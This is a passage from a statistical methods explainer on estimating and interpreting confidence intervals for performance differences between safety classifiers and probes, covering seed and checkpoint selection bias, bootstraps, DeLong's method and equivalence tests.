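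*Show Your Work* (2019) recommends a similar calculation for validation scores, done for every number of tries up to the number actually made. Readers with a smaller budget can use the resulting curve to see what score to expect. The weights above give a slightly biased estimate because they treat the observed runs as all possible runs. An unbiased version exists, but according to *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), its higher variance leads researchers to pick the worse of two models more often.

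These curves can also mislead when there are few runs. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, compared two text classifiers with 25 random settings each. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one after 13 or 20 tries, depending on the estimator, but in another sample of 25 it never did.

### One hundred seeds for each Gemini probe

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Their loss is a weighted average of error rates, so a loss of 0.01 is an error of one percentage point. They measured the gain from this selection by comparing the chosen seed's test loss with the test loss of the seed that had the median validation loss.

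Selection lowered the test loss by 0.008 on average across probe architectures, but the median reduction was only 0.003. A few architectures with very unstable results probably raise the average. The choice of architecture mattered much more. With the median seed, the test loss was 0.064 for a linear probe that averages over the text and 0.025 for the best architecture. That difference is 13 times the median gain from selection and about five times the average gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to put architecture search before extensive seed tuning.

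This advice applies when the architectures differ a lot. Three of the best probes, all trained only on short prompts, had test errors of 2.50%, 2.53% and 2.64%. The gaps between them are smaller than the typical gain from selecting a seed.

The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen one. Some of that difference is luck, because the best seed was picked using the test data. The rest may reflect a poor match between the validation and test sets. The validation data covered ordinary short prompts and short attacks, while the test data added seven other types, including very long prompts, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

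### Error bars for the best of 100

An interval for the chosen probe has to show how its test loss would change if someone trained another 100 seeds and picked again. Kramár and colleagues estimate this with a smoothed bootstrap:

1. They take the validation loss and test loss of each run, leaving out failed runs. They convert the test losses to log-odds so that simulated losses stay between 0 and 1.
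2. They fit a smooth two-dimensional distribution to these pairs by placing a small bell curve around each one.
3. They draw 100 artificial pairs from this distribution.
4. They pick the pair with the lowest validation loss and record its test loss.
5. They repeat the draw and the pick 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded test losses is the interval.

An ordinary bootstrap would skip the smoothing and redraw 100 runs, with replacement, from the actual 100. The run with the lowest validation loss would appear in 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of the redraws and be picked in all of them. The second-best run would be picked in 23% of the redraws and the third-best in 9%. About 95% of the results would therefore come from three runs, and no redraw could contain a lower validation loss than the lowest one observed.

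Using more seeds doesn't solve this. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a proof that the bootstrap fails for the maximum of a sample, and reversing the signs gives the same result for the minimum. As the sample grows, the chance that a resample has the same maximum as the original approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge to the true one. The software package *moonboot* (2024) provides an alternative that draws fewer values than the original sample contains. In simulations with 50 runs, Lourie and colleagues found that ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value about as often as they should for the best of a few tries, but far less often for the best of many.

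Smoothing fills the gaps between observed runs, but the result then depends on the shape assumed for the tail of the distribution, where there are few runs. Lourie and colleagues construct intervals for the best score itself without assuming a shape. They estimate that an informative 80% interval for the best of n tries needs about 6.25n runs, so 100 runs would be enough for the best of 16, but the best of 100 would need about 625.

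The smoothed interval also leaves out chance variation in the choice of test items. Kramár and colleagues ran the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash once at temperature zero, so its error bar covers only that variation. The chart shows both kinds of error bar, but they measure different things, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which detector's result is more certain. An interval for the lift between the detectors would have to cover both sources of variation.

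Some of the probes' error bars extend almost entirely towards lower loss. This happens when the chosen seed did worse on the test set than the bootstrap would usually predict, so training new seeds and picking one again would probably give a better result.

Kramár and colleagues also calculated how often one architecture would beat another if they ran each with 100 seeds and kept the seed that did best on validation data. Their selected probe beat both linear baselines in every bootstrap sample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the other two top methods in 51% and 48% of samples, so there is almost no reason on this measure to prefer any of the three. They may still differ in quality, because two methods with widely scattered results can also split the wins evenly.

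The description of this comparison suggests that it used the ordinary bootstrap without smoothing. If so, about 90% of the simulated contests were between one architecture's top three seeds and the other's top three. The frequency of 0.51 would then depend on very few trained probes, and another 100 seeds could change it noticeably.

### Picking a checkpoint with test labels

Researchers can also pick the best of many checkpoints from a single run. The best measurements of the resulting bias come from graph anomaly detection, a field outside AI safety. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied detectors that learn from normal graphs, such as the structures of ordinary molecules, and then try to recognize unusual ones. The shared code of the UB-GOLD benchmark evaluates each detector on the test set throughout training and keeps the checkpoint with the highest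 test AUROC. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan examined, eight also used test labels to choose checkpoints or training settings.

Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, this rule raised AUROC by 5.12 points out of 100 compared with using the final checkpoint. To find out where the gain came from, Lu and Yan ran further checks on eight of the datasets. The first three rows of the table average over three seeds and use the full test sets. The last two use one seed and split each test set in half. The intervals come from resampling the datasets.

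| How the checkpoint was chosen | Gain over the final checkpoint, in points |
|---|---|
| Best epoch on the reported test set | 5.32 [4.06, 6.49] |
| Best epoch from a run with another seed | 2.55 [1.16, 4.02] |
| Best epoch after shuffling the test labels | 3.80 [2.62, 4.98] |
| Best epoch on the reported half | 6.50 [5.11, 7.65] |
| Best epoch on the other half | 2.86 [0.88, 4.94] |

About half the gain carries over to another seed (an average of 2.55 points, while 2.77 are lost), which suggests that some detectors tend to do better before the end of training. InfoGraph-IF kept 7.15 of its 10.13 points. SIGNET and GOOD-D kept none of their gain, because the epoch chosen with another seed was worse than the final one. The 2.77 lost points may include real advantages of particular runs as well as luck. The 2.55 points are not a clean estimate of the gain on new data, because the epoch was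 chosen using the labels of the same test graphs.

When the labels were shuffled, so that the scores had no real connection to the correct answers, picking the highest of many AUROC values still gained 3.80 points. Lu and Yan treat this as an upper limit on the gain from luck, because this check considered every recorded epoch, while the benchmark's rule stops early. The split test sets measure the bias more directly. Choosing and reporting on the same half gave 3.64 points more than choosing on one half and reporting on the other.

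Picking seeds had a similar effect. Reporting the best of three seeds instead of their average raised the final checkpoint's AUROC by 2.57 points. The expected-maximum calculation predicts almost the same gain. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs exceeds their mean by about 0.955 times their sample standard deviation, on average. The standard deviations here averaged 2.70 points, so the predicted gain is 2.58 points.

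Using the same biased rule for both detectors doesn't necessarily remove the bias from the lift. In *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) compared three detectors of unusual nodes in a graph, using ten seeds. On the Photo dataset, DEMO's AUROC was 0.012 higher than NSReg's when they picked each detector's best epoch on the test set, but 0.019 lower when they picked the epoch on validation data. Selecting on the test set added 0.114 to DEMO's score and 0.083 to NSReg's. Neither difference between the detectors is large compared with the spread over seeds, so the data don't show which detector is better.

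The size of the bias depends a lot on the data. For their own detector, Hossain and colleagues found a gain of 0.045 to 0.080 on three small datasets where they had relabelled rare classes as anomalies, but only 0.002 to 0.014 on three datasets of real fraud. The 5-point figure should therefore not be applied to safety classifiers, many of which already have an AUROC above 0.97 on familiar test data and have little room for such a gain. But the same mechanism applies whenever a researcher checks test scores after every epoch and reports the best.

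### Fixed epochs and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of epochs in advance and use the final checkpoint. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes this way for 1,000 epochs and saw at most mild overfitting on validation data. But the number has to suit both detectors. Hossain and colleagues trained every detector for 400 epochs because DEMO needed that many, and they report that their own detector would otherwise have tied for first place on Photo. Researchers can use short trial runs scored on validation data to choose a suitable number for each detector before anyone looks at the test set.

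With early stopping, the researcher checks a validation score regularly, ends training when it hasn't improved for a set number of checks, and keeps the best checkpoint. This adapts to each run and saves compute, but the test result is only trustworthy if the stopping score comes from separate data. Training for eight of the UB-GOLD detectors stops after 30 checks without improvement in *test* AUROC, so the test labels determine both when training ends and which checkpoint is kept.

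Early stopping also needs suitable validation data. Lu and Yan tried choosing the checkpoint that gave held-out normal graphs the lowest average anomaly score. This rule scored about 1 point higher on average than using the final checkpoint, but it sometimes failed badly. On one dataset, a detector called SEGO scored 14.5 with this rule and 76.8 at the final checkpoint. Developers of safety classifiers usually have labelled harmful examples and can validate on both classes, which should make such failures less likely. When the validation set lacks the kinds of attack that matter most, training for a fixed number of epochs may be safer. In Lu and Yan's main experiment, a checkpoint chosen at random scored only 0.1 points lower on average than the final one.

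## How should the interval for a lift be computed?

An interval for a lift estimates how much the lift would change with different test items, different training runs, or both. The choice can change the conclusion. For one comparison in PIDS-Bench, the item-level interval runs from −0.084 to −0.058, which excludes zero, while the seed-level interval runs from about −0.17 to +0.03, which includes it. Each of these intervals is computed from paired differences.

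### Pairing the runs

In an invented example used throughout this section, a researcher trains a candidate detector and a baseline detector five times each. In each run, both use the same seed and the same random split into training and validation data. All ten trained detectors classify the same 1,000 harmful test items, with thresholds set on validation data for a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Run | Baseline's true-positive rate | Candidate's true-positive rate | Lift |
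|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.951 | +0.021 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 0.959 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.915 | 0.932 | +0.017 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.942 | −0.006 |
| 5 | 0.937 | 0.949 | +0.012 |
| Average | 0.9370 | 0.9466 | +0.0096 |

Both detectors do worst in run 3 and best in run 2, presumably because of the split. Subtracting within each row removes this shared variation. Comparing the two columns as independent groups would give a 95% interval of about −0.010 to +0.029. The paired interval, calculated below, is about a third narrower.

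Matching seeds helps only if the seed controls something that affects both detectors in a similar way, such as the data split or a shared starting model. For example, Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias in 25 copies of BERT, then trained each copy further on text with the gendered words swapped. The bias scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before this step and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it, so the two ranges overlapped. But the score fell for most copies, and the paired analysis gave an average reduction of 0.162 (p = 0.001).

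If the detectors have different architectures, the same seed gives them unrelated random weights, so pairing their runs by seed is arbitrary. Sellam and colleagues recommend treating such runs as independent. If the results are positively correlated, this makes the interval too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow.

When the baseline is a single published guard model that nobody can retrain, the researcher can keep it fixed and vary only the candidate's seeds and the test items. The result then applies to that baseline, not to the method that produced it.

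### From five lifts to a seed-level interval

The five lifts have a mean of 0.0096 and a standard deviation of 0.0108. Dividing the deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 0.0048. The 95% t-interval is then

0.0096 ± 2.776 × 0.0048, or about −0.004 to +0.023.

The multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one less than the number of lifts. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because five lifts give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Using 1.96 would overstate the evidence, because the interval would run from +0.0001 to +0.019 and just exclude zero.

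Bootstrapping the five lifts has the same problem. The researcher draws five lifts with replacement, averages them, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the averages runs from +0.0006 to +0.0176, which is 63% as wide as the t-interval. A bootstrap treats the five observed lifts as if they were the only possible ones, so it underestimates their spread, and it doesn't account for the uncertainty in that spread.

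The t-interval assumes that the lifts are roughly normally distributed, which five values are too few to check. It also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of test items, since all the runs use the same 1,000.

### Resampling the test items

An item-level bootstrap keeps the trained detectors fixed. The researcher draws 1,000 items with replacement from the test set, computes both detectors' true-positive rates on those items, and subtracts one rate from the other. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The researcher must score both detectors on the same draw to keep the comparison paired.

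For a single pair of detectors, a formula gives nearly the same result for the true-positive rate. If the candidate catches *b* items that the baseline misses and misses *c* that the baseline catches, then

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

Suppose *b* is 32 and *c* is 11 in run 1. The standard error is then 0.0065, and the interval runs from +0.008 to +0.034. This interval supports the claim that run 1's candidate beats run 1's baseline on items like these. The interval would be biased if the researcher had chosen run 1 for its high lift.

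To get an item-level interval for the average of all five lifts, the researcher scores every run on the same draw and averages the five differences. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) uses this method for medical image classifiers and calls it a hierarchical bootstrap, although it averages over seeds without resampling them. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) more clearly describes a similar interval as "conditional on the trained checkpoints" and lists the result for each seed separately.

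Bootstrap draws should follow the structure of the test set. For metrics that use both classes, the radiology paper draws from each class separately, so every resample keeps the original class balance. Related items should be drawn together. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) resamples groups of texts that are identical after normalization. PIDS-Bench's set of reformatted prompts contains 666 prompts in three formats each, for 1,998 rows, so an item-level bootstrap should draw prompts rather than rows.

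The bootstrap is also unreliable when the detectors rarely disagree. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) compares models on test sets of 150 to 198 items and uses an exact McNemar test when fewer than ten predictions differ. This test uses only the disagreements, each of which would be equally likely to favour either detector if the two were equally good.

The exact test can matter even with more than ten disagreements. In the first section's example, of 200 items, the candidate caught 18 that the baseline missed and missed 8 that the baseline caught. The formula above gives a lift of 5.0 points with an interval from 0.05 to 9.95, which excludes zero. But 26 fair coin tosses split 18 to 8 or more unevenly 7.6% of the time, so the lift isn't significant at the usual 5% level under the exact test.

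### DeLong's method for AUROC

Each harmful item's contribution to AUROC depends on the benign items, and vice versa, so AUROC isn't a simple average over items. DeLong's method, which is standard in medical statistics, therefore gives each item its own value. A harmful item's value is the share of benign items that score lower, and a benign item's value is the share of harmful items that score higher. Ties count as half.

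In the first section's AUROC example, the harmful items scored 0.9 and 0.6 and the benign ones 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful items have values of 1 and 0.5, and the benign ones 0.5 and 1. Each pair averages 0.75, which is the AUROC.

For a lift, the researcher computes these values under both detectors and subtracts the baseline's value from the candidate's for each item. Then

variance of the AUROC lift = (variance of the harmful items' differences / number of harmful items) + (variance of the benign items' differences / number of benign items)

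Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08 for 500 harmful items and 0.06 for 2,000 benign ones. The variance is 0.0064/500 + 0.0036/2,000 = 0.0000146, so the standard error is 0.0038. A lift of 0.010 would have an interval of about +0.003 to +0.017. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from the harmful items, so collecting more benign ones would hardly narrow it.

DeLong's method needs no random draws, but it gives only an item-level interval. Averaging each item's differences over several runs first gives an item-level interval for the average lift. Neither DeLong's method nor the bootstrap works well when AUROC is very close to 1, which is why Shire and Kim omit item-level intervals for AUROC in PIDS-Bench.

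### Combining seeds and items

When every run judges the same items, the results form a table with a row for each seed and a column for each item. Each cell holds the difference between the detectors' verdicts, which is 1 if only the candidate flags the item, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 if they agree. With *S* seeds and *N* items, the variance of the average lift is

seed variance / *S* + item variance / *N* + interaction variance / (*SN*)

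The seed variance is how much the lift would vary between runs if the test set were unlimited. The item variance is how much the difference for each item, averaged over all possible seeds, varies between items. The interaction variance is the remaining variation, such as when the candidate happens to miss an item only in run 4.

Suppose these variances in the example are 0.000086, 0.012 and 0.030. The three terms are then 17, 12 and 6 millionths, which add up to 35 millionths. The standard error is the square root of this sum, 0.0059.

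More seeds reduce the seed and interaction terms but not the item term. The spread of the five lifts reflects only the seed and interaction terms (17 + 6 = 23), which is why the t-interval had a standard error of 0.0048. The item-level bootstrap of the average lift reflects the item and interaction terms (12 + 6 = 18). A researcher who can't estimate the interaction separately can add the squared standard errors from the t-interval and the bootstrap. This counts the interaction twice and makes the interval slightly too wide.

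| What varies | Standard error | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items, run 1 only | 0.0065 | +0.008 to +0.034 | The candidate from run 1 is better than its baseline |
| Test items, average of five runs | 0.0042 | +0.001 to +0.018 | These five trained candidates are better on average |
| Training runs | 0.0048 | −0.004 to +0.023 | The training method is better on these test items |
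| Both | 0.0059 | −0.007 to +0.026 | The training method is better on items of this kind |

The last row uses the multiplier 2.776 again, which is somewhat cautious because the item term is known more precisely than the seed term. Using 1.96 would give an interval from −0.002 to +0.021, narrower than the one for training runs alone. That can't be right, because the last row includes an extra source of uncertainty.

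A common mistake is to treat the 5,000 cells as 5,000 independent results. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.0029, about half the correct value, and an interval from +0.004 to +0.015. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analysed the same mistake in a dataset of over 100 million Netflix ratings, where each customer rates many movies and each movie has many ratings. Resampling individual ratings would understate the variance due to customers by a factor of about 646 and that due to movies by about 56,200. In the five-seed example, treating the cells as independent would understate the seed term by a factor of about 1,000.

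### The two-way bootstrap

A two-way bootstrap resamples both seeds and items. Sellam and colleagues developed a version for comparing models trained with several seeds, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It works as follows:

1. Save every run's score for every test item, for both detectors.
2. Draw *N* items with replacement. Use this one draw for all the runs of both detectors.
3. Draw *S* seeds with replacement. If the runs are paired, use the same seeds for both detectors. If they aren't, draw separately for each. If the baseline is fixed, draw seeds only for the candidate.
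4. Compute the metric for each drawn run on the drawn items, average the results for each detector, and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Sellam and colleagues showed that leaving out one of the two draws can make the p-value too small. They compared the extra training described above with a version that used the gender-swapped text from the start, with 25 seeds for each. The second version's bias score was 0.064 lower. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

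Using one draw of items for all the runs is essential when they share a test set. If each seed gets its own draw, the effect of which items are drawn partly averages out across seeds, whereas a real test set that happens to favour the candidate does so in every run. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) makes this point and reruns all its seed-averaged tests with a shared draw. By contrast, *Inference Dynamics* (2026) resamples three seeds and then resamples images within each selected seed.

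Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for this kind of table. He shows that for large tables the two-way bootstrap, which resamples rows and columns separately, slightly overestimates the variance, mostly because it counts the interaction between rows and columns about three times.

This reassurance doesn't extend to five seeds, because resampling five runs captures on average only 80% of the seed variance. Bootstrapping the five lifts was too optimistic for the same reason. In the example, the expected terms are 14, 12 and 16 millionths instead of 17, 12 and 6, which gives a standard error of about 0.0064. This is slightly too large because the overcounted interaction outweighs the missing seed variance. With little interaction, it would be too small. Even here, the interval would typically run from about −0.003 to +0.022, which is narrower than the cautious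 one in the table because the bootstrap doesn't widen the interval as the larger t multiplier does.

Sellam and colleagues' proof requires many seeds and many items, and it covers only metrics that are averages over items, such as accuracy. They expect the method to work for AUROC too but haven't proved it.

### Choosing thresholds inside each run

If the method sets its threshold on validation data, each run needs its own threshold, which should stay with the run whenever the bootstrap draws it. Using one average threshold for all runs would hide part of the variation that users of the method would see. Similarly, if the method keeps the best of five detectors, each repetition needs five new detectors.

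When all the runs share one validation set, an unusual validation item can affect every threshold, and keeping each run's threshold fixed leaves this source of random variation out of the interval. To include it, the researcher can also resample the validation items in each repetition and choose the thresholds again from the resampled items.

### One comparison, two very different intervals

PIDS-Bench includes a comparison in which the item-level interval and the seed-level test lead to different conclusions. To reduce false alarms on harmless prompts about security, Shire and Kim added 419 such prompts to the training data and retrained DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3, keeping the five seeds and all other settings unchanged. They then compared the false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 on the 872 public prompts and the 600 prompts written for the benchmark.

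In the table, a negative change means fewer false alarms. Shire and Kim report item-level intervals and p-values but no seed-level intervals, so the last column is calculated from their rounded figures.

| Detector and prompts | False-positive rate | Change | Item-level interval | Paired t-test, p | Wilcoxon test, p | Seed-level interval (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, public | 0.461 → 0.390 | −0.071 | −0.084 to −0.058 | 0.13 | 0.125 | −0.17 to +0.03 |
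| DistilBERT, written | 0.484 → 0.012 | −0.472 | −0.504 to −0.438 | 0.0003 | 0.0625 | −0.58 to −0.36 |
| DistilBERT, all | 0.470 → 0.236 | −0.234 | −0.253 to −0.215 | 0.0031 | 0.0625 | −0.34 to −0.13 |
| DeBERTa-v3, public | 0.314 → 0.310 | −0.004 | −0.014 to +0.005 | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.09 to +0.08 |
| DeBERTa-v3, written | 0.481 → 0.001 | −0.480 | −0.515 to −0.445 | 0.0002 | 0.0625 | −0.58 to −0.38 |
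| DeBERTa-v3, all | 0.382 → 0.184 | −0.198 | −0.218 to −0.179 | 0.0004 | 0.0625 | −0.25 to −0.15 |

The recalculation starts from the p-value. For DistilBERT on the public prompts, a p-value of 0.13 with five pairs corresponds to a t value of 1.90. The t value is the change divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.071/1.90, or about 0.037. Multiplying by 2.776 gives a margin of 0.103 on either side of −0.071. Rounding in the published figures could move the ends of these intervals slightly, by about 0.005 for DeBERTa-v3 on the public prompts.

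On the written prompts, which resemble the added training examples, the reduction is so large that the choice of interval doesn't matter. It does matter for DistilBERT on the public prompts, where the seed-level standard error is more than five times the item-level one. An analysis based only on test items would have missed most of that uncertainty. Shire and Kim rely on the seed-level tests because the added prompts affect each training run separately, and so they call this reduction "suggestive rather than established." Seed-level tests are the right choice for a claim about the training data, but the item-level interval still describes the average change for the ten DistilBERT models they trained.

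Matching the seeds seems to have helped very little. For both detectors on the public prompts, the recalculated standard error is almost the same as for two independent groups of runs, which implies a correlation near zero between runs with the same seed. The added prompts probably changed training enough that a seed that produced many false alarms without them wasn't especially likely to produce many with them.

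Shire and Kim also repeated the training with 100, 200 and 300 added prompts, again with five seeds, and found no trend on the public prompts. The added data left F1 on the ordinary test set almost unchanged. On prompts from specialized fields such as law and medicine, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa-v3 and from 0.889 to 0.862 for DistilBERT.

### Why the Wilcoxon test stops at 0.0625

Four of the six Wilcoxon p-values in the table are exactly 0.0625, although the changes range from −0.198 to −0.480. The test ranks the five differences by absolute size, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If the method had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so there would be 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The two most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, and their combined probability is 2/32,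 or 0.0625. This is the lowest two-sided p-value that five pairs can give, so the test can't reach the 5% level however large the lift is.

DistilBERT's p-value of 0.125 on the public prompts is 4/32, which means that four of the five runs improved and the exception had the smallest change. In the invented example, the only negative lift is the second smallest in absolute size, so the p-value is 6/32, or 0.19. The paired t-test gives 0.12 for the same data. It can go below 0.0625 because it uses the sizes of the lifts and not only their ranks, but it assumes that the lifts are roughly normally distributed.

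### When the splits overlap

The methods so far assume a fixed test set. Some researchers instead redraw the split between training and test data for every run. This captures more sources of random variation, but the results are no longer independent. With an 80/20 split, two training sets share on average 80% of their examples, and two test sets share 20% of theirs. If the dataset happens to favour the candidate, most of the splits will too. The lifts therefore vary less than they would if each run used newly collected data, which makes an ordinary t-interval too narrow.

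Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose a correction. If the lifts from any two splits have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over *J* splits is

(1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × expected sample variance

The correlation is hard to estimate, so they approximate it by the share of the data used for testing. With *n*₁ training items and *n*₂ test items, this gives

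corrected variance = (1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁) × sample variance

Suppose the five lifts in the example had come from five random 80/20 splits of one dataset. Then *n*₂/*n*₁ is 0.25, and the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45. This raises the standard error by half, from 0.0048 to 0.0072, and widens the interval to about −0.010 to +0.030. With 100 splits, the factor would still be 0.26, because repeatedly splitting the same data can't replace collecting more.

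Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition task. They drew 500 sets of 300 examples and compared a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on each. They set the tests to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test for repeated splits had a much higher rejection rate, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. The approximation does not account for how much the results depend on the particular training set, so the corrected interval can still be somewhat too narrow or too wide.

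The correction isn't meant for designs with a separate, fixed test set. For those designs, the ordinary t-interval accounts for variation across new splits of the same training pool. If the runs share most of their training examples, it gives little information about how the lift would change with a newly collected pool.

### When the methods disagree

Reasonable methods can give different answers for the same data. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of using validation data to choose training settings. He trained classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions and everyday images on five subsamples of the training data, each with the same three or five seeds. For each of 45 differences in test AUROC, he computed three intervals:

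- one from a statistical model with separate random effects for subsamples and seeds;
- one from a two-way bootstrap over subsamples and seeds;
- a t-interval for the five subsamples, after averaging over seeds.

He counted the methods as agreeing if all three intervals included zero or all three excluded it on the same side. They agreed in 31 of the 45 comparisons. In the other 14, some intervals included zero and others didn't, but no two excluded it on opposite sides.

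Ten of the 14 disagreements were over differences of 0.007 or less. The other four involved larger differences on chest X-rays with small training sets. In all four, the intervals from the model and the two-way bootstrap excluded zero, while the t-interval included it. For one of these, a difference of 0.051, the model's interval ran from +0.014 to +0.088. The five-lift example showed the same pattern, since the bootstrap interval excluded zero and the t-interval did not. The methods agreed much more often on the gap between validation and test AUROC, in 44 of 45 comparisons, and many of those differences were larger.

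All three of Buturović's intervals treat the test images as fixed. This probably matters little for the chest X-rays, which have 21,348 test images, but more for the skin lesions, which have 2,003. An interval for a safety classifier tested on a few hundred attacks would also need a term for the variation due to the choice of test items.

With only a few seeds, the t-interval is the safer choice for the variation between runs, and researchers can add the item term to it as in the example. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* is stricter and counts a claim only if the two-way bootstrap agrees with a t-interval that has two degrees of freedom, and therefore a multiplier of 4.303. Researchers should choose their rule before seeing the results, since picking among three intervals afterwards is another way of selecting a favourable result.

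## What does it mean when the interval crosses zero?

If the 95% interval for a lift includes zero, we can't tell which detector is better at that confidence level. This doesn't show that the lift is zero or that the detectors are equivalent, because the interval also includes other values. The right conclusion depends on whether any of those values would be large enough to matter.

A 95% interval contains every lift that a test at the 5% level would not reject. In the previous section's five-run example, the interval ran from −0.004 to +0.023. The estimate, about +0.010, fits those data best, and a lift of +0.019 fits them as well as zero does because both are equally far from the estimate. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings of statistical results, including the beliefs that a non-significant result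 shows no effect and that it shows a small one. Even a large effect can fail to reach significance in a small study. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that people with advanced statistical training also often misread p-values and intervals.

### The smallest lift worth having

To interpret an interval, an operator needs to compare it with both zero and the smallest lift worth having, below which the operator would not adopt the candidate. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, define this threshold as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their comparison of two ways to train an image model, they used 0.01 AUROC because a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated method. They acknowledge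 that they chose this value during the analysis. Researchers should fix this threshold before anyone sees the results, so that they can't pick a value that gives the verdict they prefer.

For a safety classifier, the value is easier to choose at the operating point than in AUROC. If a service receives 5,000 harmful requests a month, one extra point of true-positive rate means 50 more detections a month, which the operator can weigh against the cost of the new detector. An AUROC lift of 0.01 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of extra detections.

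The table shows the main verdicts for a smallest useful lift of 0.01. The intervals are invented.

| Verdict | Position of the interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better by a useful margin | Entirely above +0.01 | +0.013 to +0.025 |
| Better, but perhaps not usefully | Above zero, but includes +0.01 | +0.002 to +0.018 |
| Practically equivalent | Entirely between −0.01 and +0.01 | −0.006 to +0.004 |
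| Not worse by more than the margin | Above −0.01, but includes zero and +0.01 | −0.004 to +0.023 |
| Undecided | Includes both −0.01 and +0.01 | −0.030 to +0.025 |

Some intervals that cross zero still support a decision. An interval from −0.030 to +0.005 doesn't show whether the candidate is better or worse, but it rules out a useful lift, which is enough reason not to adopt it.

Statisticians call the fourth verdict non-inferiority. It is useful when the candidate has some other advantage, for example when it is a probe that costs far less to run than the guard model it would replace. The largest loss an operator would tolerate can differ from the smallest gain worth having. The same operator might accept losing one point of true-positive rate to switch to the probe, but require a gain of three points to switch back.

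Claims of equivalence rarely come with a margin set in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none had one. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to +1.34. It included zero but also extended past Singh's margin of 2 points.

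A researcher who didn't set a margin can still report which lifts the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) gives the smallest margin that would contain each interval, but calls it an exclusion bound, not a finding of equivalence.

### Two one-sided tests

The usual test for practical equivalence reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the detectors differ by at least the margin, and the data have to show otherwise. There are two ways to differ by that much, so the researcher runs two one-sided tests:

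- Is the lift above −margin? The test statistic is (estimate + margin) / standard error.
- Is the lift below +margin? The test statistic is (estimate − margin) / standard error.

Suppose five paired runs give an average lift of +0.001 with a standard error of 0.003, and the margin is 0.01. The two test statistics are 0.011/0.003 = 3.67 and −0.009/0.003 = −3.00. With five runs and a 5% error rate, the first must be above 2.132 and the second below −2.132. Both tests pass, so the detectors are practically equivalent on this metric.

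Suppose the standard error is 0.009 instead. The statistics shrink to 1.22 and −1.00, and neither test passes. The estimate is the same and both intervals include zero, but the conclusions differ.

| | Standard error 0.003 | Standard error 0.009 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | −0.007 to +0.009 | −0.024 to +0.026 |
| 90% interval | −0.005 to +0.007 | −0.018 to +0.020 |
| Ordinary test against zero, p | 0.76 | 0.92 |
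| Verdict | Practically equivalent | Undecided |

The second experiment has a higher ordinary p-value but provides less evidence of equivalence, so a high p-value cannot replace the equivalence test.

Both one-sided tests pass exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. We use a 90% interval because each test allows a 5% error on its own side, and the true lift can't be both too low and too high.

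Knopov and Shvai's first comparison had only two runs per method. The difference in AUROC was 0.0056, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to +0.043, so the result was inconclusive. They then applied the test to public collections of image and text classifiers that other researchers had trained many times. Four of their results, measured in accuracy with a margin of 0.01, show how the verdicts differ.

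| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimizers, image classification | 10 | −0.0002 | −0.0080 to +0.0077 | Equivalent |
| Two learning rates, MNLI text task | 25 | +0.0040 | +0.0028 to +0.0052 | Different from zero, but equivalent |
| Two learning rates, SST-2 text task | 25 | +0.0084 | +0.0067 to +0.0101 | Different from zero; equivalence undecided |
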